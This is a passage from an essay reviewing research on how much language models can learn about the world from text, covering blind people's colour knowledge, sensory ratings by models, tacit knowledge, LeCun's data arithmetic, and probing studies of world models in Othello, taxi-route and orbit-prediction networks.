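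Ostarek and colleagues also pointed out that before a person can infer anything from the fact that an ostrich is a bird, they must learn that fact, probably by hearing it. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, showed that even this knowledge can come from word patterns. They used simple programs that learn to predict which words occur near which others. The similarities these programs found between animals correlated modestly with how both groups had sorted the cards, and also reflected how closely the animals are related. The programs, like the people, captured colour much less clearly than shape.

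In *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, and disputed only how people use it. Programs that track which words appear in the same contexts made mistakes that no person had made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Blind and sighted people also agreed with each other more than either group did with the programs. If people learned that lions have fur by tracking how often "lion" appears in the same contexts as "fur", they should make the programs' mistakes too.

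Whichever side is right about the mechanism, the exchange supports the Moderate form of the hypothesis. Few blind people have touched a flamingo or a rhino, so most of what they know about them came through language, including things nobody had told them. The support is limited because they already knew from touch what feathers are. Locke allowed that a blind person who had felt other shapes could learn the shape of a statue from a description.

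A later study by the same research group, described in Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021), tested knowledge of colour facts separately from understanding of colour. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all the sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and two books not to. They reasoned in the same way about objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that its people used for power. When asked why a natural object has its colour, about a third of each group said that it just does. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that "talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts."

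This is roughly what we would expect from reporting bias. Learning the colour of bananas from language depends on one fact that people seldom mention, while thousands of remarks about road signs, paint, ripening and fashion bear on why things have the colours they do. Large language models, which take in far more words than anyone hears, have also learned many of the single facts.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues looked for signs of such reasoning by asking blind and sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. They paired things that benefit from many colours with things of similar shape that don't, such as a fairy-tale book with an instruction manual. Blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other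 sighted people. In both groups, the answers closely followed separate ratings of how much colour would help the object do its job. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. A sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.5 with those of each group. It also gave more colours to objects that benefit from them, though it began its explanation for the instruction manual with "Most I've seen". Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as text-only, but other researchers treat GPT-4 as a model that also learned from images, so training on images may have influenced its answers.

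Some differences between blind and sighted people remain even where both know the facts. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier experiment could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people mimed animals less often than sighted people, but there was no such difference for objects that people handle. For a banana, people in both groups might begin by pretending to peel it.

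### Can a model rate a smell?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used in two large surveys. Seven scales measured general qualities, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience it through each of the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso.

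People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Learned from | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
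| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of human agreement on every sensory and movement scale. When Xu and colleagues compared how the ratings arranged whole sets of words, the OpenAI models again did worst on movement, while the Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses. Possible explanations the researchers consider include that people describe movements less often than sights, and that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

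To estimate the effect of learning from images, the researchers measured how strongly human ratings on each scale correlated with those for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of picturing, for example, and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most strongly correlated with sight, and the strength of that correlation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26 per cent.

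The result suggests that pictures supply something that text lacks, but the models in each pair differ in other ways too. The study's figures for taste show that pictures can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Photographs seem unlikely to have taught a model which words people associate with flavour, so a larger model or more text probably accounts for much of the improvement.

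An earlier study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), produced much more favourable results. The researchers imagine explorers who reach a planet whose inhabitants are gone, leaving only a huge archive of text, and ask how much the explorers could learn from it about how those beings perceived the world. To answer the same question about humans, they asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of sensations are, after showing each model three examples of human ratings. The table gives the highest correlation they report between a model's answers and people's.

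| Sense | What the pairs came from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Speech sounds | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The score for speech sounds is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed with each other only at 0.46, and no model could be expected to do much better. GPT-4's answers also reproduced the colour circle and the similarity between notes an octave apart.

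But the highest scores are for sensations that people learned long ago to measure. The models received each colour as a code, such as #FF0000 for pure red, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers. Anyone who understands the code can calculate much of the answer. Musicians have also written at length about octaves, and GPT-4 mentioned them when it explained its ratings. The models did worst on differences between instruments, such as an oboe and a trumpet, for which nobody has an equally familiar scale. The study therefore shows more about how well people have described some kinds of perception than about how much a model can infer about sensations they haven't described.

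Marjieh and colleagues also found no special benefit from images. GPT-4 improved on the older models' average by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which they attribute to richer training text.

The two studies also measured different things. Information about how sensations relate to one another is enough for a model to place orange closer to red than to green, just as newspaper text was enough to place American cities relative to one another. Xu's scales require a rating of amount, from none to a great deal, and a model with a lot of information about flowers could still use such a scale differently from most people.

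In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 English words, then compared how the model and people arranged words according to their ratings. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's ratings for movement, where the correlation reached only 0.345.

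A few thousand ratings can't describe the smell or feel of everything else in the dictionary, so the model must already have contained much of the relevant information. From the ratings it learned what people mean by a high or low score, much as the octopus in Michael's story learns from A when she shows it the two ends of each colour scale. But further training on questions and answers about the senses improved the model's ratings much less, so part of the gain came from practice at this particular task.

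Results for abstract concepts also depend on how researchers question the models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that when 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts in their own words, none had a correlation above 0.38 with people's lists, while the human benchmark was above 0.9. The models came closer to people when asked to rate properties instead.

All these tests concern facts about experience, such as that people experience lemons mainly through taste and that quinine is bitter. A model with perfect ratings would reproduce those facts, but a cook adjusting a sauce needs to know how sour that particular sauce is, and someone has to taste it to find out.

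### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a huge crowd, he noted, without being able to say how. He also noted that they can communicate more of this knowledge with help, as when police had witnesses build up a face by choosing from a collection of noses, mouths and other features. How much people can tell therefore depends partly on the means they have for telling it.

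His best-known example is cycling, which he had discussed in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a bicycle travelling at speed v and tilted at an angle θ, the curve that balances it has a radius of

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At five metres per second and a tilt of two degrees, that is about 73 metres, and at half the speed it is about 18. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

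The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Bicycling on the Moon* (2007) that cycling can be put into words. A beginner fails, he said, because she has no time to apply the rule for balancing before she falls. Where gravity is weaker, the bicycle would topple more slowly and a rider might be able to follow written instructions. Machines can calculate quickly enough on Earth, and engineers have built small robots that balance on bicycles. A physics textbook therefore contains more of the skill for a machine than for a person. It still doesn't contain the weight of a particular bicycle or the delay in a particular motor, which someone has to measure.

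### Lasers that only visitors could build

Collins had begun by studying physicists in Britain and North America who were trying, in the early 1970s, to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Published articles described the design, but after interviewing the physicists, Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working one. Talking to an intermediary who knew the literature but had never built the laser wasn't enough, and some people failed even after dealing with a successful builder.

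One obstacle to building the laser was that the lead from a capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short. A circuit diagram shows what connects to what but not how long the wires should be, so a builder could follow it exactly and still build a laser that didn't work. People who copied the layout of a working machine kept the lead short without knowing that it mattered. The scientist whose machine they copied might not have known either, and so might have been unable to tell them.

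Other knowledge failed to spread for ordinary reasons. The laboratories were rivals, and Collins found that scientists could appear helpful while withholding important details. Even a willing expert may not realise what a visitor needs to hear, and the visitor doesn't know what to ask. Grice's maxim works badly here because the expert has misjudged what the visitor already knows.

Collins later watched physicists deal with a similar problem in Glasgow. A group in Moscow had measured how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating once set in motion, and Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes what they learned when they worked with the Russians in person. The crystal hung from a fine thread that needed a very thin film of grease, and one of the Russians applied it by drawing the thread across the bridge of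 his nose.

Because Collins wrote this down, a language model can now learn it from text. He later distinguished knowledge that people could state but don't from knowledge that they can't state or use as a set of instructions. The nose grease and the short wire belong to the first group, which he called relational tacit knowledge because what goes unsaid depends on the relations between people. It includes secrets, things nobody thinks to mention, and things nobody has noticed. The second group includes bodily skill, such as balance, and a kind of knowledge he called collective. For example, riding a bicycle in traffic requires a sense of what other road users will tolerate, which differs from city to city and changes over time. Collins believed that people could acquire this sense only by living among those who have it.

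His laser study shows that the published articles left out some of the skill needed to build the laser. It is sometimes cited as proof of a stronger claim, that experimental skill can't be written down. But the articles were short, only a few years old and written by competitors. Hobbyists now build a simpler relative of the TEA laser at home from instructions on the web, so much of the missing knowledge could evidently be stated once people had worked out what mattered. Recording every conversation in those laboratories would have helped with secrets and with advice that passed between colleagues, but not with the length of the wire until somebody noticed it.

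### Experiments that nobody writes up

Scientists also leave out results that they could easily state. Usually no one can say how many, because nobody has a list of all experiments. An exception is TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers chosen by competition and keeps a record of every one. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits traced 221 of these studies in *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014).

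Researchers had published about 62 per cent of the studies with strong results and 21 per cent of those that found no effect. Researchers, rather than journals, were mainly responsible for the gap, because they had never written up almost two-thirds of the studies that found no effect, compared with about 4 per cent of those with strong results. Many said they had lost interest or thought nobody would publish the paper. Two later published evidence for their original idea from smaller and less representative samples.

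These percentages are the kind of mention rates that the banana example needed. Suppose 100 experiments find a strong effect and 100 find nothing. The literature will contain 62 successes and 21 failures, and a reader who takes it at face value will think that such ideas work three times out of four. Dividing each count by its mention rate recovers the true proportion, but it can't identify which ideas failed. The rates come from survey experiments in one programme, and rates in chemistry or medicine may be quite different.

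A complete record of conversation would include most of these failures, though not the feel of a jar lid. Researchers complain to colleagues about experiments that didn't work, and they email each other the tables.

### What the voice adds

A transcript of those complaints would lose the tone in which people made them. Linguists use the word prosody for the pitch, loudness and timing of speech. To measure how much of it the words already imply, Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, took a large collection of English audiobooks and had language models predict the prosody of each word from the text. If P is some feature of the voice, such as loudness, and T is the text, their mutual information is

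I(P; T) = H(P) − H(P | T).

A model's errors in predicting prosody from text give an estimate of H(P | T), the uncertainty about prosody that remains once the text is known. Wolf and colleagues found heavy overlap between the text and the voice's pauses, loudness, duration and pitch. Both the word itself and the words around it helped predict these features, but the text never determined them completely, so the voice carried some information that the text did not.

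In *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (2025), some of the same researchers found that reliable prediction of a word's prosody requires the three to eight words before it, depending on the prosodic feature. Only the first one or two words after it help.

Audiobooks probably make the overlap look larger than it is in conversation. The narrator reads the same text that the model receives, and has to work out from it how each line should sound. Friends in conversation may express things that their words don't, such as by saying "great" in a tone that means the opposite. In later work on speech from television and podcasts, members of the same group estimated that sound carries more than ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as the words of a single sentence do. Longer context would narrow that gap, since a listener who knows that the train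 has just been cancelled doesn't need to hear the tone of "great" to recognize the sarcasm.

Some of what text can't predict about a speaker's voice comes from an accent, a cold, or chance variation, and isn't information about the world. The rest mostly concerns the speaker's feelings and attitude, which writers can convey in other ways, such as "she said drily" or a row of emoji. Recordings of private calls would preserve much more of this than transcripts, but a text-only model could learn only from the transcripts.

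### The four-year-old's 115 terabytes

Yann LeCun thinks the gap between text and experience is so large that simple arithmetic can reveal it. He repeated the calculation in an interview reported by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news article from 30 November. A typical large language model, he said, learns from about 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text that anyone can freely get from the internet. At three bytes each, that comes to

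20–30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60–90 terabytes,

which he rounds up to 100. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

A four-year-old has received at least as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build a different kind of system at his own company, AMI.

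The figure for the eyes is reasonable. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or a little over a megabyte. But LeCun's estimate has changed a great deal. In a March 2024 post on X, he put the rate at 20 megabytes a second and concluded that a child had seen 50 times as much data as the biggest models. With his newer figures, the child and the models have seen about the same amount.

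LeCun's figure for text is too low if it is supposed to cover nearly everything public. At three bytes each, the 510 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the indexed web would be about 1,500 terabytes, or 13 times what the child has seen. Neither ratio is much help in judging who has more to learn from, because bytes measure the size of a signal and not how much can be learned from it about the world. A child who looks at a blank ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's method, equal to 2.4 billion tokens, which is more than half of the public Nepali text that Arkios's developers could find.

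Most of what reaches the eyes is highly repetitive. A kitchen looks nearly the same from one second to the next, and both eyes see nearly the same kitchen. Text is repetitive too, but in each sentence a writer reports something picked out of many hours of experience, and the sentences in a training corpus come from millions of people.

LeCun anticipated this objection in his 2024 post. He agreed that vision is more redundant than text, but argued that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. If every frame were unrelated to the one before, a child could never discover that objects stay put. This is a good reason to think that visual data are useful for learning. But redundancy also means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much the child has learned.

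The number is very different if we measure what people do instead of what reaches their eyes. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reviewed tasks such as typing, speaking and solving puzzles, and estimated that human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, a four-year-old's waking life comes to 72 megabytes, and LeCun's total is 1.6 million times larger. The smaller figure is surely too low as a measure of learning, since children learn much that they never act on. But both ways of counting are defensible, and they differ so much that a comparison depending on just one of them can't support a conclusion about what text lacks.

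Blind children are a more direct test. They receive little or none of the 115 terabytes, and still learn to talk and reason. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli who, at the age of four, already knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. LeCun responded to this kind of objection in the same post, saying that people can become intelligent without sight or hearing but not without touch, which also carries a lot of data. He may be right about touch, and Kelli's case can't refute him, because she could feel things with her hands. But her case does mean that human intelligence doesn't depend on the 115 terabytes of vision at the centre of his calculation.

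His conclusion could still be right, because the missing data are concentrated in particular subjects, which the arithmetic doesn't reflect. Text contains far more about tax law or the rivers of France than any child will see. But by the age of four, a child has spilled, stacked, dropped and squeezed things many thousands of times and felt the result each time. People write about very few of those moments, and they hardly ever record how hard they squeezed.

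## What do these gaps mean for the world models inside language models?

Language models contain partial world models, and their gaps only roughly match what text leaves out. Some gaps exist because nobody wrote the information down. Others exist even though the text contained everything the model needed, either because training did little to reward using it or because the model failed to retain it while generating a response.

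People often treat three separate questions as one: whether a language model has a world model, whether that world model is accurate, and whether its errors fall where text has gaps. A language model could have a detailed but inaccurate world model, or an accurate one that covers only what people write about.

### Beakers, board games and maps

Researchers usually look for a world model by probing. They run many texts through a language model and record its internal activity as lists of numbers. Then they train a small separate program, the probe, to predict some fact from those numbers, and test it on texts that weren't used to train it. If the probe does well, the activity contained information about that fact.

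In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed BART and T5, two models trained on ordinary text, for facts that change during a story. If a chest contains only a key and someone picks up the key, the chest is now empty, though no sentence mentions this. One set of test texts described beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other set came from simple text adventure games.

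The probe of T5's activity got every fact right for 75.5 per cent of the beakers, compared with 62.7 per cent for assuming that nothing had changed. In the games, it was right about 96.9 per cent of objects, compared with 81.8 per cent for always giving the most common answer. It recovered the complete situation only 14.3 per cent of the time for the beakers and 53.8 per cent for the games. Models trained only on these texts did no better than the simple guesses, so most of what the probe found in BART and T5 came from training on ordinary text.

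A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether changing the information changed the model's output. They gave T5 two texts about the same beakers, one in which the first beaker was emptied and one in which the second was. They then took the model's internal activity for the first text and replaced the part about the second beaker with the same part from the other text. Neither text had described both beakers as empty, yet 75.4 per cent of the instructions T5 then produced made sense if both were. Without the swap, the figures for the two texts were 37.9 and 29.1 per cent. This intervention is stronger evidence than a probe, because changing information that a model ignores would not change its output in the right way.

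The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, in order, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move about one time in 10,000. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate rose only to two in 10,000, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

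A probe could read the state of each square from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activity so that the probe read a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, while unchanged predictions would have averaged 2.68. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

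Linear probes got more than a fifth of the squares wrong, which at first suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it is trained to distinguish "my disc" from "my opponent's disc" instead of black from white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the information in the wrong terms.

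Othello transcripts have no reporting bias, because they list every move and the moves completely determine the board. The experiments show that learning to predict a record can produce a world model when the record is complete.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models trained on ordinary writing represent where places are and when things happened. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Meta's Llama 2 and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the places' positions. Other probes accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in when historical figures died. When the researchers left a whole country out of a probe's training, it still put that country's places in roughly the right direction from others, but not in the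 right spot. They also found single neurons that tracked dates. Fixing one of these at different values changed a smaller Llama 2 model's predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book had come out.

Much of this map may already exist in word statistics, as it did for the American cities in Louwerse and Zwaan's newspapers. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that probes can also recover rough coordinates from static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. A place name's similarity to certain ordinary words correlates with its latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, though none of those words states a coordinate. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the pattern to people mentioning two places or dates together more often the closer they are. The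 same regularity makes the months form a circle inside a model.

These findings weaken the claim that a language model has built a map by some process of its own. They support the implicit-world hypothesis, because they show that language contains geographic information and how that information got there.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can predict the next step very well with little or no world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. On a grid 1,000 rows high, a program that ignored the board and picked a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

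They then trained networks on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and a third from random wandering. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal. On trips it hadn't seen before, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

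The researchers' main test used pairs of routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, so the same turns are possible next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 for treating such pairs alike. The map the researchers drew from the third network's routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a much better map, so scattered errors didn't seem to explain the result.

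The researchers also added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Turns replaced | Network trained on shortest routes | Network trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network that had learned from random wandering and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity at least nine times in ten that the taxi was there. They could also recover which intersection came next for 89 per cent of the legal moves they tested. To test whether the network used this map, they altered its record of the taxi's position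 when the taxi was one move from its destination. The network chose the move that would have been right from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used a random intersection instead.

Beckmann and colleagues think the network goes wrong because it loses track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. On long routes, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for a different intersection can become stronger. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the success rate on detours from 63 to 72 per cent, so this explains at least some of the failures. Vafa and colleagues had correctly observed that the network's routes were inconsistent with each other, but the routes alone couldn't show whether the map or the network's use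 of it was at fault.

The reply doesn't work for the other two networks. The one that gave the best directions had a clear record of only 13 per cent of intersections, and the one trained on altered street lengths had 17 per cent. The amount of data can't fully explain this. The network trained on altered street lengths was the same size as the one trained on wandering and learned from about a third as many tokens (1.7 billion), yet it scored lowest of all on the test with pairs of routes.

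A more likely explanation is that people who take the shortest route never make pointless turns, so their routes contain little about where those turns lead, while random wandering covers them all. Human writing is much more like the shortest routes, because writers also choose what to include for a purpose. If the comparison holds, a model could answer common questions very well and still lack the facts needed to answer an unusual one.

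### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts planets' positions would also learn the law of gravity. They trained a network on 20 billion tokens of positions from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in where the planets went next.

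According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's law should pick up the task from a few examples. They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, it found that the network's forces varied with cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). It found a different and equally meaningless formula for each of four other samples. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

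The force in this test depends on the planet's own mass, but the planet's positions contain little information about that mass, because a light planet and a heavier one can follow almost the same path around a sun. This is the problem of two worlds that produce the same text. But it doesn't fully explain the network's failure, because each planet's distance from its sun can be calculated from the positions, and none of the five formulas contained the inverse square of that distance.

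Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and Sanborn's group used ordinary numbers instead and added small errors during training to make the network more robust. When the network could use 100 earlier positions, a probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it could use only two, the probe read the force better than the shape.

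The first network had learned something like Johannes Kepler's geometry, which described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The second had learned something closer to Newton's forces. This evidence comes only from probes, and the researchers knew which quantities to look for. But it suggests why learning to predict may not uncover a deeper law. Training reduces prediction error, and the network that fitted ellipses made smaller errors.

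### Do the gaps match the text?

Gurnee and Tegmark's results offer some support for a match between gaps in text and gaps in models. Their probes did much worse for places within New York City, such as schools, churches and housing projects, accounting for only 36 per cent of the variation in position. People write far less about a particular housing project than about Los Angeles. But locating places within one city also takes much finer detail, so thin coverage may not be the only reason for the lower score. A better test would compare places at the same scale that differ in how often the training corpus mentions them.

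In Othello, the gaps in what networks learn don't match the gaps in their training data. The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them to draw the board as well. The boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The transcripts contained enough information to get every square right, but the networks had kept what they needed to predict the next move. As in the detective novel example, training on prediction rewards learning some facts more than others.

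Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a language model can infer from a text what sort of person probably wrote it, including that person's beliefs and goals, and use this to predict what comes next. Andreas bases this on a survey of earlier experiments. Models never observe anyone's state of mind, but beliefs and goals affect what people write. A passage that refers to the "so-called moon landing" will probably continue differently from one in an astronomy textbook.

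If his proposal is right, a model of writers' beliefs should include facts that everyone relies on but no one mentions, such as that floors continue beyond doors, because these facts shape what people write. Such a model could also correct for reporting bias, because someone who writes "green banana" probably expects readers to imagine a yellow one otherwise. But it would miss any fact that no writer knew and that affected nobody's choices. If every writer shared a mistaken belief, the model would contain the mistake, and nothing in the writers' beliefs would mark it as false.

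### One reality or one language?

If words and pictures reflect the same world, models trained separately on each might come to represent it in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea that appearances are shadows of a deeper reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that text, images and other data are projections of one underlying reality, and that models come to approximate its statistical structure.

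Huh's group gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked whether items that one model placed close together were also close together in the other. Agreement was greater for better language models, but reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. More detailed captions also increased agreement, as one would expect if models can converge only on what both kinds of data record, so even complete agreement would not show that text contains what captions omit.

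Critics have since questioned what the agreement means. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained networks scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity and trained ones scored 0.612, so the networks' shared design could account for much of the apparent agreement. The trained models also agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. But the measure may be a poor way to detect shared knowledge, since it rated untrained networks as more alike than trained ones.

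*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues suggesting that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more common as the space of possible correlations grows. The paper also raises an older philosophical problem. If something inside a model responds to horses and to cows seen at dusk, correlation alone can't settle whether it represents horses or "horses and cows at dusk". Finding the same response in two models doesn't solve this, because both could be making the same mistake.

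A third criticism is that models do converge, but towards the structure that language imposes on experience rather than that of the world itself. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws this conclusion from a study of 58 models, each trained on one kind of data, which found that they converge towards language. If so, agreement between a vision model and a language model would be weaker evidence about the world than it appears.

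The strongest new support comes from an intervention in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). For each word, the paper identifies the change in a model's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some words, approximately maps these changes from one model to another, even for words not used in the fitting. The researchers took the change for a word from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the activity for one region of a picture in a model that handles images. The second model then named a different object in that region.

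This shows that the two models arrange concepts alike and can use each other's arrangement. But the image model had also learned from language, so the experiment can't show whether the similarity comes from a shared reality or a shared vocabulary. Fitting the rotation also required matched words, so the models needed a little outside help, as Michael's octopus did.

### Learning from more than text

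Besides learning from text and images, the leading models of 2026 go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful approaches more likely.

The checker can provide information that no writer did, such as what happens when a computer runs a program. Bender and Koller's Java example lacked this information. If a developer runs the model's programs during training and rewards those that work, the model learns from what the computer did. The model then has a source of information besides text, though the limit on what anyone can extract from text still holds.

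AI systems have also produced much that nobody had written before. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. No model can copy a proof that doesn't exist yet, so these results support what Janus wrote in 2022, that a dataset can teach more than its ablest author knows.

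They don't show that text alone was enough, because the models had trained on checked answers as well. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject. A theorem follows from its axioms whatever the world is like, so proving it takes a great deal of computation but no new information about the world. A few pages can state everything a proof depends on, but no amount of reasoning from those pages would reveal a particular fact about the world, such as the colour of a mug on a desk in 1987.

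### Private text at the time of use

A model can now use private facts that were never in its training data, because people give it access to their accounts. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. An agent with access to a newcomer's work email could look up how quickly Priya had answered earlier requests, even though no published text mentions her.

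This changes how much missing conversation matters in practice. A model may not need to learn facts about one person's life in training if it can look them up when that person asks for help. The agent still works from a partial record, since it can't read what two colleagues agreed in a corridor. It also has to keep track of what it reads.

*PragWorld* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AAAI 2026 conference, tested that last ability with small changes to conversations. In one example, a speaker asks whether someone left oranges in the garage and hears that he left the watermelons there. Swapping the two fruits changes what is in the garage. Other changes turned "didn't" into "did", "and" into "or", or "all" into "some". The researchers made 500 altered conversations by hand from 77 originals, and another 2,114 with the help of GPT-4 and simple programs. Each came with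 a yes-or-no question.

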